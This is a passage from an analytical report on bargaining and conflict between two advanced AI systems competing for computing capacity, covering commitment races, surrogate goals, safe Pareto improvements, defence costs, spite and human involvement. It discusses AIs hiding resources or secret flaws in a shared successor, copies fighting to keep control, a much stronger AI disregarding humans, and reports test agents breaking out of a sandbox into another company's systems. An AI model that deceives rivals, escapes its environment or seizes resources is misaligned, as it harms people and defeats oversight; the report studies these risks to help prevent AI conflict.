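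A and B would first have to agree how much weight to give each goal. Suppose the successor maximises w times A's goal plus (1 − w) times B's, and they set w at 0.58. If both AIs value every unit of capacity equally, the successor gives all 100 units to A, because each unit adds more to the weighted total when A gets it. If both value capacity by its square root, A gets about 66 units. If both care about percentage growth in their capacity, A gets 58. So the weight doesn't determine the split until the AIs agree how to measure each goal, and A would gain by exaggerating how much it cares about additional units. They could avoid this by fixing shares instead of weights, but they would still disagree about which shares within the bargaining range to choose.

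Next, both AIs would have to check that the successor would do what they had agreed. Suppose the treaty gives B 42 percent of the capacity, but B suspects that the successor secretly serves only A. If B thought this more than about 24 percent likely, it would rather fight, because its expected share under the treaty would fall below the roughly 32 percent (0.76 × 42) it could expect from fighting. A, with 58 percent, would tolerate only about a 17 percent risk that the successor secretly served only B. The AIs could build the successor together, at a site both monitor, from parts both understand. But the better engineer might still be able to hide a flaw, and a successor simple enough for both to understand might be less capable than either of them.

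Transferring control of the resources is the next difficulty, because an AI that has given up some of its machines may be briefly easier to defeat. If the treaty is worth 58 units to A, A gains by attacking whenever its chance of winning rises above 72.5 percent, and B gains by attacking whenever A's chance falls below 47.5 percent. Suppose A starts with 60 units and B with 40, each AI's chance of winning equals its share of the capacity currently in use, and machines are out of action while they change hands. B could then safely transfer about 17 units at once, and A about 23. Small alternating transfers would be safer than one large one, and would become safer still as the successor grew strong enough to resist whichever AI broke the treaty.

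An AI might also hide resources, or its knowledge of a flaw in the successor. If A secretly kept 10 units in addition to the 100 it and B had declared, it probably couldn't do much with them. It would have about a 9 percent chance of beating a successor ten times its size, and it would risk its share under the treaty by attacking. A secret flaw in the successor would be more dangerous. If A knew of one that gave it an 80 percent chance of seizing everything, it would expect 64 units from an attack and only 58 from the treaty. Searching for hidden data centres wouldn't reveal such a flaw, so it would only partly protect B. The successor could reduce an AI's share if it caught the AI cheating, but this wouldn't deter an AI that expected to win.

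All of this requires AIs that can design a powerful successor and understand each other's designs. Clifton warns that early AIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can do either. Designing the successor could also weaken whichever AI does it. If A spent a quarter of its 60 units on the design while B kept arming, A's chance of winning would fall from 60 to about 53 percent. The two AIs would need a smaller deal about sharing the work before they could make the larger one. Until then, they would have to rely on the self-enforcing splits and regular payments described earlier.

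### When both AIs insist

Suppose A and B solve all these problems and can make promises that neither can break. They could still fight, because they could also bind themselves to demands. Each must decide whether to insist on a deal near its own end of the bargaining range or accept what the other wants. They split the savings from peace equally if neither insists, and they fight if both do.

| | B accepts | B insists |
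|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | A gets 58, B gets 42 | A gets 50, B gets 50 |
| **A insists** | A gets 66, B gets 34 | A gets 48, B gets 32 |

By insisting rather than accepting, A gains 8 units if B accepts and loses only 2 if B insists. Let q be the chance that B accepts. A does better by insisting when 8q is greater than 2(1 − q), or when q is above 0.2. The same is true for B, so each AI should insist if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to accept. If both think so, A binds itself to take 66 units, B binds itself to take 50, and they fight, which leaves 80 units between them.

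Each AI has only guessed wrongly about the other's plan. Neither has made an error of logic or hidden anything about its strength. They can fight even if both guess correctly. In one equilibrium, each insists with probability 0.8, so they fight 64 percent of the time. A then gets 51.6 units on average and B gets 35.6, and each would get more if both accepted.

More destructive weapons wouldn't necessarily make the AIs more cautious. If a fight destroyed half of the capacity and the demands stayed the same, A would insist only if it thought B was more than 71 percent likely to accept. But the bargaining range would widen to between 30 and 80 units for A, allowing more extreme demands. If A demanded 78 units and B demanded that A take only 32, each would again lose just 2 units by fighting rather than giving way. A chance of less than 10 percent that the other would accept would then be enough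 for each to insist.

Letting programs read each other doesn't remove the problem either. DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting for people who prefer different times. A flexible program demands its owner's preferred time but gives way if the other program never will. A stubborn program always demands its owner's preferred time. If each owner thinks the other will probably send a flexible program, each does best by sending a stubborn one, and the meeting never happens. This can happen even when the programs read each other perfectly, because each owner has to choose a program before seeing the other's.

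### The race to commit first

In the example, the AI that commits first gets the better deal, if the other finds out before making its own commitment. If A visibly binds itself to insist, B's best reply is to accept, and A gets 66 units. If B commits first, A gets 50. Either AI gains 16 units by committing first rather than second.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could push AIs to make drastic commitments far too early. He says an agent that chooses actions purely by their expected consequences will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will usually give in to a believable threat itself. He compares two such agents to drivers in a game of Chicken, in which two cars speed towards each other and the first driver to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

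Kokotajlo argues that the race to commit penalises careful thought, even for intelligent AIs that notice this danger. While B is studying game theory, it might learn that A has already committed, and would then have to give way. Each AI therefore has a reason to commit early, when it knows little and may be less wise than it will be later. He also points out that the outcome depends on the order in which the AIs learn about each other, which may differ from the order in which they act. An AI that can predict its rival's commitment may feel pressure to give way before the rival has done anything.

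He also considers the objection that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He thinks AIs could be different because they could bind themselves by changing their code, and others might find it easier to confirm the change. Concern for reputation might also restrain AIs less if the stakes in a single dispute were high enough. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but he says the stakes justify much more thought.

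An AI might try to escape the race by making its choice before looking at its rival. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) relied on this idea, but its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days. He then claimed only that his solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into a disaster. Not looking protects A from pressure, but the payoffs above suggest why that isn't enough. If both AIs refuse to look, nothing stops both from insisting.

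A firm policy of ignoring threats has a similar limit. If B knew that A would never give in to a commitment meant to pressure it, B would have no reason to make one. But B might have committed before learning of A's policy and be unable to back down. The AIs could agree that commitments take effect only after a delay, so that each could see the other's and withdraw its own, but they would still have to settle which of them withdraws.

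### Which division is fair?

Two AIs could also make incompatible demands without any wish to exploit each other. An AI might bind itself to refuse unfair offers, because otherwise rivals could keep taking advantage of it. But several divisions of the capacity have a reasonable claim to be fair, and all of these are inside the bargaining range:

| Rule | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |
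| Equal shares of the savings from avoiding a fight | 58 | 42 |
| Shares in proportion to the odds of winning | 60 | 40 |

If A follows the last rule and B the first, their demands add up to 110 units.

Even sophisticated rules can conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying by different theories of bargaining. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains over fighting. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get from a deal. Both recommend 58–42 in the running example. But if A has no use for more than 60 units, it can use only 60 of the 80 it would win in a war, so its expected payoff from war falls to 36. The Nash solution then gives A 52 units, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives it about 50. If A demands 52 and B will give it only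 about 50, they fight over a difference of about 2 units and destroy 20.

Disagreements like this seem more likely between AIs trained separately by different developers. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares such AIs to people from different cultures. In an experiment where one person proposes how to split some money and another can reject the offer, average offers by Western students usually fall between 42 and 48 percent. Across fifteen small-scale societies, they ranged from 25 to 57 percent. An AI that learned to bargain mostly against similar systems could do well in training and still clash with an unfamiliar rival.

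The two AIs could try to choose a fairness rule together, but each rule favours one of them, so they would have to bargain over the rule. They would face the same problem in looking for a fair way to choose the rule. Center on Long-Term Risk therefore doubts that greater intelligence guarantees a solution. It accepts that many advanced AIs might be reasonable enough to look for principles both sides could accept, but sees no guarantee that training will select for such AIs.

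### A second chance after a clash

Clifton suggests that AIs could make commitments in layers. If their first commitments turned out to be incompatible, they would be bound by a second commitment to try another way of bargaining before they fight. A third would apply if the second failed, and so on.

This could help if early versions of the AIs had hastily adopted crude first demands. But the second layer also affects how the AIs behave in the first. Suppose A and B know that if both insist, the second layer will give them the 58–42 split. Insisting is then worth 8 units more than accepting, whatever the other does, so both will insist and the first layer will settle nothing. This does no harm if the second layer works. But they still have to agree on its terms, and if they fail, they face the same fight.

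One of the possible remedies Clifton lists is a rule that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for bargainers with different standards of fairness. An AI that follows it will accept less than it considers fair, but only if the other side also gets slightly less than the first AI thinks it deserves. Suppose A thinks a 60–40 split in its favor is fair, and B thinks 50–50 is. B will accept less than 50 units if A gets just under 50, and A will accept less than 60 if B gets just under 40. They can therefore settle on just under 50 for A and just under 40 for B, which wastes about 10 units, while a fight would destroy 20.

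The rule also gives A no reason to exaggerate. If A claimed that 66–34 was fair, it would still get just under 50 units, but B would get just under 34, and more units would go to waste.

But the rule can fail if one AI's standard gives the other less than its war payoff. For example, if B thought A deserved only 45 units, A would rather fight. The rule can also fail if an AI has already bound itself to take 66 units, because it couldn't then accept 50. Even after they settled, both AIs would want to use the 10 idle units, which could restart the argument. They would need to destroy those units, give them away, or bind themselves never to touch them.

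### Surrogate goals

Other proposals accept that some threats will fail and try to make the result less harmful. One is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal whose only purpose is to attract threats that rivals would otherwise aim at something valuable. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term in a blog post the next year.

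Suppose B might threaten to wipe one of A's data centres unless A gives up some capacity. A could modify itself to object to something harmless slightly more than to losing the data centre. Clifton's example is B running a simulation of clouds. A would then concede to a threat to simulate clouds about as readily as to a threat against the data centre. B would have a small reason to prefer the new threat, and could expect to extract about as much from A as before. If A refused and B carried out its threat, B would waste some processor time instead of wiping a data centre.

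B would have to be confident that A really cared about clouds. Carrying out the new threat would also have to be no worse for B than carrying out the old one. DiGiovanni says that surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. He also points out that developers could rule them out by accident. For instance, they might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then leave no humans to ask.

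Surrogate goals have a more basic limit in disputes over resources. They can redirect threats to destroy things, because B gains nothing from the destruction itself. But if B attacks to seize A's processors, simulating clouds instead would not give B the processors.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalized in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is *safe* if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of replacing a war over territory with a lottery at the same odds, like the one described earlier. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses similar reasoning to show that one game can have a reliably better outcome than another, even if nobody can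 predict how either would turn out.

The appeal is that A and B wouldn't have to agree on a fair division. If both insisted, they would draw lots for the undamaged capacity instead of fighting, and nothing would change in the other three cases.

But the lottery could change how they bargain. Once a clash is worth 60 units to A and 40 to B, each does better by insisting, no matter what the other does, so they will always end up in the lottery. B might have good reason to refuse it. If B thought there was a 90 percent chance that A would accept, B could insist and expect about 48 units without the lottery. With the lottery, A would insist too, and B would expect 40.

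DiGiovanni therefore describes the aim as making conflict less harmful while bargaining as if it were as harmful as before. He discusses two ways to make this precise. The first would require an AI to make the same demands it would have made if its rival had refused to take part in the improvement. The second, which is stricter, would require it to make the demands it would have made if it had *known in advance* that its rival would refuse. For example, an AI that demands 60 percent whether or not its rival takes part meets the first condition. It fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known in advance that the rival would refuse. Researchers haven't settled whether the second condition is necessary.

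#### Renegotiation

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate when their plans would clash. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome that is on both. Otherwise, they carry out their original plans.

If their lists differ, the AIs could be left with the same disagreement as before. The researchers show that, under certain assumptions, neither player has a reason to refuse a minimum that gives each the least it would get in any outcome that wastes nothing. In the table above, that is 50 units for A and 34 for B. A can safely offer to settle for anything that gives B exactly 34 and itself at least 50, because B gets no more than it would by conceding. B can likewise offer to settle for anything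 that gives A exactly 50 and itself at least 34. The two offers overlap at 50 for A and 34 for B.

This fallback saves only 4 of the 20 units that a fight would destroy, because the original demands were close to the ends of the bargaining range. If a fight destroyed half the capacity and the demands stayed the same, the fallback would save 34 units. The fallback leaves each AI no worse off than if it had surrendered completely, so it would be most valuable when a fight would be far worse than surrender.

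The fallback could also encourage bolder demands. An AI that insists now does at least as well as one that accepts, so both might always insist. They would then always get 50 and 34, slightly less than their averages of 51.6 and 35.6 in the earlier equilibrium, when insisting risked war. The guarantee depends on each AI believing that its rival won't respond to the offer by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the 2024 version needs revision because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The proofs also assume that the AIs commit independently, so they don't directly cover a race in which one AI commits first and announces it.

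#### Selling the losses to an outsider

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, try to leave each party's incentives unchanged. The parties play a substitute game whose moves have no effect of their own, like words written on slips of paper, and commit in advance to what they will do after each result. If the substitute game's payoffs have the same structure as the original's and are all at least as good, the parties should play it the same way and end up better off.

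By their results, A and B can't achieve this by destroying resources or paying each other. Three of the four outcomes in the table already use all 100 units, so neither AI can get more in any of them without taking it from the other. An outside party makes an improvement possible. It would work like this:

1. A and B commit not to fight if both insist. A will get 48 units and B 32, as they would expect from a fight, and the 20 units they save will go to whoever holds a certain contract.
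2. They sell the contract to an outsider and share the price equally.
3. They decide whether to insist or accept, as before.

If the outsider thinks there is a 64 percent chance that both will insist, the contract is worth up to 12.8 units to it. A and B would then get 6.4 units each, whatever happened next. This raises every payoff by the same amount, so neither has a new reason to insist. Together, A and B would get the full 100 units on average.

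The deal is an ordinary bet for the buyer, which could lose money. The scheme also requires that the buyer can't influence the dispute, that A and B make no other commitments before the sale, and that the price doesn't affect what they expect of each other. The first condition may be hard to meet if the buyer is another powerful AI, since it would gain 20 units from a clash and might try to provoke one. Alternatively, two pairs of AIs with separate disputes could exchange contracts, so that each pair received whatever the other would have wasted.

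Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the versions without outsiders on randomly generated two-player games, with 50,000 games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Allowing the players to destroy resources, and especially to pay each other, made safe improvements much more common than under earlier methods. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, because the players could use payments to shift gains between them.

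Most of these methods require an AI to prove how it would have behaved in situations that never arose. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards, which may be easier to arrange between AIs that can't read each other's code. DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help. He worries that earlier AIs, or the people overseeing them, could make crude commitments that rule out these improvements. He has also found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

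### When a little credibility is worse than none

These remedies work best when AIs can make and verify promises almost perfectly. AIs will probably gain this ability gradually, and Clifton warns that partial progress could make conflict worse. As commitments become more believable, AIs may make more threats, including some they end up carrying out.

Suppose A and B have settled on a 58–42 split, and A considers binding itself to fight unless B gives it 66. A gains 8 units if B gives in, but loses 10 if B refuses and they fight. The threat is worth making only if B is more than about 56 percent likely to give in.

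B would give in if it were sure that the threat was binding, because 34 units is better than the 32 it expects from a fight. But B keeps 42 units if A is bluffing, so it refuses if it thinks a bluff is more than 20 percent likely. Better ways of proving commitments would make this suspicion less common. If they raise the chance that B gives in from 50 to 60 percent, A starts making the threat, and the chance of a fight rises from zero to 40 percent, with an expected loss of 8 units. The risk falls to 10 percent if B is 90 percent likely to give in, and disappears only when B is certain to. Even then, B gives up 8 units to A to avoid a fight that A had no reason to start before its threats became believable.

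## When would fighting cost an AI less than keeping the peace?

The examples so far count what a fight would destroy but leave out the resources that keeping the peace would use. Two rivals that agree not to fight may still have to spend resources guarding against each other for as long as both exist. A fight could also destroy much less than a fifth of the capacity, or mainly destroy things that neither AI cares about. In each case, A and B would save less by making a deal, and at some point they would save nothing.

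### The price of permanent defence

Powell describes how war can occur without hidden information or a sudden shift in power. Suppose each side has to spend part of its resources on its forces in every period to deter the other. A side that fights and wins can stop this spending and use all its resources for its own purposes. If deterrence takes up enough resources, fighting may be the better choice.

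Powell's example is a letter President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, when he was considering a war against the Soviet Union before it acquired a large nuclear force. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter a Soviet attack, but he worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely would drive the country to war or into some form of dictatorship.

In the running example, suppose A devotes 15 of the 100 units to defence in every period and B devotes 10. They might use this capacity to watch for intrusions, maintain backup copies and search their own software for flaws. Peace then leaves 75 units for the AIs' own goals. A fight leaves 80, and the winner can use them all. A still expects 48 units from fighting and B expects 32, so no division of the 75 satisfies both.

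If defences use a share m of the capacity, the bargaining range shrinks from dR to (d − m)R. The range is only 5 units wide when defences use 15 units, and it disappears when they use more than 20.

Powell's full condition also counts any advantage from rearming and attacking first. If that advantage raised the attacker's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, A would expect 52 units from attacking and B 36. Defences that used more than 12 units would then rule out a deal.

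*Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models a similar choice between two countries. War can destroy resources, but it locks in the winner's gains and ends the need to arm. A peaceful settlement avoids the destruction, but the countries have to renegotiate it later under the threat of war. The model also includes trade, which war would end. If A and B gained 10 units per period by trading, peace would leave them 85 units after 25 units of defence spending, and a deal would be possible again.

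### Could the winner disarm?

This argument assumes that victory removes the threat, but in wars between states it often doesn't. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) counts 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 of which ended while both sides could still fight. After such a war, both sides may have to keep paying for their defences.

An AI might find total victory even harder to confirm, because a beaten rival could have hidden copies of itself. The winner might also have other rivals to deter. If A or B won but still had to spend 10 units on defence, it would have only 70 left for its goals, and both would do better by sharing the 75 that peace leaves. Fighting makes sense on these grounds only if the defence spending it saves exceeds the resources it destroys.

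A and B could also cut their defences together. Suppose A's chance of winning equals its share of their combined defence spending, which is 15 out of 25, or 0.6. If A cut its spending to 6 units and B cut its to 4, A's chance of winning would still be 0.6, and 90 units would be left to divide. Any deal that gave A between 48 and 58 of those units would be better for both than fighting.

But B could secretly keep spending 10. Its chance of winning would rise to 62.5 percent, and it would expect 50 units from attacking, compared with at most 42 from the deal. The binding programs described earlier could enforce disarmament if each AI could check what the other was doing. That would be hard, because a list of undisclosed software flaws takes up almost no space, and the processors that search for flaws can also calculate pi.

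Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) ask what might allow countries to live in peace without arming at all. In their model, each country could seize only part of the other's output. This suggests that AIs could also keep the peace with little arming by building machines that stop working when anyone else takes control of them, so that an attacker would have less to gain.

### How much would a fight destroy?

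If A found a flaw that let it take over B's machines without shutting them down, the fight might destroy less than one unit. The bargaining range would then be less than one unit wide, and even modest defence spending would eliminate it. If A and B instead bombed each other's data centres and power stations, they might lose half of everything, so they would gain far more from a deal.

Sabotage would hurt a patient AI less than an impatient one. Suppose a fight shut down all 100 units for a month but did no lasting damage. An AI that planned to use the capacity for ten years would lose less than 1 percent of it, while an AI with a deadline that month would lose all the capacity it could still have used.

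*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) includes a scenario for testing whether an AI would start a fight in which it had very little to lose. An AI agent has to process a large dataset on a machine that is running out of memory, partly because of another program's memory use. The agent could make its own code more efficient, or it could permanently shut down the other program, which would free up memory without damaging any hardware. The other program is a simple script that can't fight back, so the scenario tests willingness to attack more than how a contest between two AIs would go.

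A fight also destroys less when one side wins quickly. Leventoğlu and Slantchev model a war as a series of battles, each of which destroys resources and may cause one side to collapse. Suppose each battle destroys 2 units and has a 10 percent chance of ending the war. The war then destroys 20 units on average, as in the running example. If each battle has a 50 percent chance of ending the war, the average falls to 4. A fight between near equals seems more likely to be long, while an AI with an overwhelming advantage could expect to win quickly, with little destroyed.

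Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, similarly finds that the greater the advantage of attacking, the shorter, more decisive and less damaging wars between states tend to be. This leaves states that do fight better off, but it also reduces what they would have gained by making a deal instead.

Expecting a short war can weaken deterrence. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, both sides want to settle as soon as possible, so neither can credibly threaten to fight for long after a surprise attack, which makes such an attack less risky. In some cases the fighting escalates anyway, and the two sides lose more than the prize was worth before they make peace.

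These are all costs to the AIs, and the bargaining theory gives AIs no reason to avoid damage they don't care about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) considers a war between AI systems that leaves humans with an environment they can't survive in. Machines that didn't need people to maintain them might regard this as a minor loss. More generally, Clifton points out that a conflict could be costly by human standards but not by the AIs' own.

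### A rival too weak to bargain

Suppose B has only a 1 percent chance of winning, and a fight would destroy half a unit of the 100 at stake. A expects about 98.5 units from a fight and B expects about 1. Any deal they both prefer to fighting gives B between about 1 and 1.5 units. If watching B uses up more than half a unit of A's resources per period, and eliminating B would end the need to watch it, A would rather fight.

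A party with almost no chance of winning a fight can get little more from a deal than the value of the damage it could do. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a similar conclusion about humans and a much more capable AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, which may be less than it had before the two sides met.

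In Mohseni's model, suppose the AI needs nothing from humans and doesn't care about them. Humans can then keep the share they need to be as well off as before only if they could make the AI lose more than that share of what it could produce with all the resources. The more the AI can produce, the smaller the fraction a given loss represents. The same logic should apply to a weak AI that faces a strong one.

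B could improve its position by supplying something A needs or by becoming more dangerous to attack. If B could ensure that its defeat destroyed 10 units, A would expect only 89.1 units from a fight, and a deal could give B as much as 10.9. But B would have to convince A that it would cause the damage, and A would have reason to look for ways to disable B first.

Mohseni also cites Barnett's counterargument that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. This applies to weak AIs too, because A would gain only the small share that B would otherwise hold by eliminating it. A's choice may therefore depend mostly on how many resources it would need to watch B and how likely B is to become stronger.

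### Does AI favour attack or defence in cyberspace?

If attacking is easy, A and B both have to devote more resources to defence, and an attacker is more likely to capture the other's machines intact. This increases the resources needed to keep the peace and reduces the losses from fighting. If defence is easy, both effects reverse. The balance between cyberattack and defence could therefore matter a great deal, but researchers disagree about how AI will change it.

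Attackers can choose where to strike. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) notes that defenders have many systems to protect, while an attacker only has to succeed once. It warns that new AI systems could increase the attacker's advantage, partly because the most capable ones are becoming more expensive to run.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which attackers hide new vulnerabilities in the patches they submit to software projects. Research on this method found that attacking costs about a thousandth as much as defending, and that automated defences catch only around 62 percent of attempts. Much of the defender's cost comes from human experts reviewing patches by hand, so the cost gap between two AIs might be smaller.

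An attack usually takes many steps, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that each one gives the defender a chance to notice. For example, if a defender has a 20 percent chance of spotting each step, a ten-step attack stays hidden about 11 percent of the time. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers because it is good at detection but struggles with deception.

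*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents attacked their opponents while defending identical systems of their own. When a defence counted as successful only if it kept services running, neither attack nor defence had a significant advantage. This is some direct evidence against the claim that AI inherently favours attackers, but the agents were 2025 systems in a short competition. Two AIs with months to prepare and different software to protect could get very different results.

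In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Hugging Face detected them almost immediately with the help of its own AI agents. The episode is therefore some evidence that AI helps attackers and some evidence that it helps defenders. *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that AI will help attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. If that is right, fights with small losses would be most likely while AIs were still poor at making binding deals.

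*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that there is no single answer to how AI will affect the balance. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says the changes could be significant but hard to measure. A and B might therefore disagree about how a fight would go, which would be another obstacle to a deal.

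### Fighting across long distances

Defence may have a clearer advantage between galaxies. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an essay by Millidge about invasion ships that travel at close to the speed of light. An invader can use equipment at home to launch its ships, but it can't count on similar equipment at the destination to slow them down. The ships must therefore carry fuel for braking, which the invader also has to accelerate. If each tonne of ship needed nine tonnes of fuel to stop, the invader would have to launch ten tonnes for every tonne that arrived.

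A projectile doesn't need to stop, so destroying a distant target takes much less energy than capturing it. An AI that only wanted more resources would gain nothing directly from the destruction. An AI might still attack out of spite or to remove a future threat.

This argument doesn't apply to space near Earth. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in military technology and in moving and tracking objects in space favour attackers. The first AIs to compete for resources would probably be on or near Earth, where they could easily reach each other's machines.

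### AIs that want their rivals to lose

So far A and B have cared only about their own shares, but an AI could also want its rival to have less. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. Such an agent might want to harm everyone, harm a particular group or take revenge. A spiteful AI loses less from a destructive fight because it values the damage to its rival.

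Suppose each AI judges an outcome by its own share minus k times the other's. With k = 0.5, A values a 58–42 split at 58 − 21 = 37 and a fight at 48 − 16 = 32. It still prefers the split, but by only 5 points instead of 10. A now needs at least 54.7 units, and B will let it have at most 61.3. The width of the bargaining range is:

dR × (1 − k)/(1 + k)

The range therefore shrinks from 20 units to 6.7. At k = 1, any gain for one AI is an equal loss for the other, so no deal can be better for both than fighting, however much the fight would destroy.

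Milder spite can be an advantage in bargaining. If only A is spiteful, with k = 0.5, the bargaining range for A runs from 54.7 to 68 units, instead of starting at 48. Macé and colleagues think training could favour spite because other agents may give in more often to an agent that seems willing to bear large losses.

### How training could produce spite

Training could also directly reward an AI for harming a rival. Suppose two AIs score 50 and 51 on a task, and developers keep whichever scores higher. The first AI could give up 2 points to reduce the second's score by 5. It would then win by 48 to 46, even though both had done worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that selecting systems on relative performance lets one agent gain from another's loss.

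The pressure should be weaker when there are more competitors. An AI that learned to maximise its lead over the average of its rivals would have k = 1 with one rival but only k = 0.1 with ten. If A and B both had k = 0.1, the range would still be about 16 units wide. Contests between two AIs are therefore the most worrying. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* examines how organisers should reward results in tournaments between submitted strategies, where the same problem arises.

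Macé and colleagues list two other possible sources of spite. An AI that learns from human behaviour could copy people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. A useful tendency could also generalise badly. For instance, AIs in training might learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. If nobody betrayed anyone, the punishment would never happen, so training would never reveal that it was too harsh.

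Developers could reduce these pressures by selecting AIs on their absolute performance, training them on fewer zero-sum games, and filtering the human examples they learn from. Macé and colleagues see a risk that an AI with good goals could get worse deals if others thought it less spiteful, but they expect this effect to be small. They are less sure that the changes would work, because a misaligned AI's goals might bear no predictable relation to its training.

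### Unforgiving and risk-seeking AIs

Two AIs that would rather punish each other forever than compromise could also clash. If A insisted on a 60–40 split and B on 50–50, Clifton expects they would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments. But these demands would come from the AIs' goals, so neither would want to drop them after a clash. The layered commitments and fallback deals described earlier would therefore be much less useful.

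An AI with a taste for risk is easier to deal with, because Powell's lottery gives it the gamble it wants without the destruction.

Replacing the fight with a lottery doesn't help if the AIs are spiteful. At k = 1, a fight gives A an average lead of 48 − 32 = 16 units. A lottery over the undamaged capacity with the same 60–40 odds would raise that lead to 20, so B would rather fight. At 58–42 odds, the average lead is 16 again, and neither AI gains by avoiding the fight.

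### When part of an AI gains from a fight

As an earlier example showed, the copies that control an AI could choose to fight to stay in control. A group of copies could also start a fight because it would get much of the gain while others suffered most of the losses.

Suppose A would get 58 units from a deal, and the copies that run its attacks would receive a tenth of them, or 5.8 units. If A fought and won, these copies could keep a fifth of the 80 surviving units, or 16. With a 60 percent chance of winning, they expect 9.6 units from a fight, so they would rather fight. The rest of A would expect 38.4 units from a fight, compared with 52.2 from the deal. The copies that run the attacks wouldn't need to control A if they could launch an attack on their own and B held all of A responsible.

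*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that this kind of internal conflict is common in organisms, companies and governments, and could occur in advanced AI too. A system often delegates parts of its task to sub-agents with different goals, and those goals can distort or replace the system's own goal.

Similar agents don't always act together. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The other 500 may have had the same goals, since small differences in what each agent saw could have led them to act differently. Copies with a shared goal might also split between two courses of action. Still, B would be unwise to assume that a promise from one copy of A would bind all the others.

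The other copies could offer the attackers resources to keep the peace. In the example, the attackers would need at least 3.8 more units, and the rest of A would be 13.8 units better off without the fight, so both groups could gain from a deal. The two groups would face the same obstacles as A and B, including hidden information and promises that are hard to enforce. But a deal might be easier to reach between copies than between rival AIs, because copies with the same design might understand each other better.

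## How do humans and other AIs change the bargaining?

So far, this report has considered only bargaining between A and B. But they would probably share the world with humans and other AIs, who might gain from a fight between A and B, join it, or make one of them a better offer.

### Humans can make a fight more expensive

Suppose humans would notice a fight between A and B and recover 30 of the 100 units while it lasted, for example by disconnecting machines that neither AI was guarding. The fight would still destroy 20 units, so the winner would hold only 50. If A and B care only about what they keep, they would see this as equivalent to a fight that destroys half of the units. A now expects 30 units from fighting and B expects 20.

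This reduces several of the dangers described earlier:

| | Without humans, a fight takes 20 units from the AIs | With humans, it takes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Deals that both AIs prefer to fighting | A gets 48–68 | A gets 30–80 |
| Does B make a low offer and risk a fight with a strong A? | Yes | No, because the loss is above 37.5 percent |
| Rise in A's chance of winning that would make a very patient B attack first, if B expects good terms later | More than 0.25 | No rise is enough |
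| Total the AIs would need to give up a surprise attack | 104 units | 65 units |

It does less to prevent incompatible demands, because a wider bargaining range leaves room for more extreme ones. It also depends on humans having time to act. If A could seize B's machines within a minute, humans might recover nothing.

Humans gain 30 units from the fight in this example, so they have a reason to provoke one. They could tell B that A was about to attack. But B would know about this motive and might ignore even a true warning.

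Humans might also join the fight before it ended. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* extends the bargaining theory to a state with an enemy on each side. It finds that war can break out on both fronts even if only one rivalry involves private information, because the result of one war affects the odds in the other. If one enemy starts a war, the other may join before the balance of power shifts against it. The state in the middle may also start one war early to strengthen its position for the other. If A stood between B and humans, B's uncertainty about A's strength could therefore draw humans into a war too.

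### When humans stop being a threat

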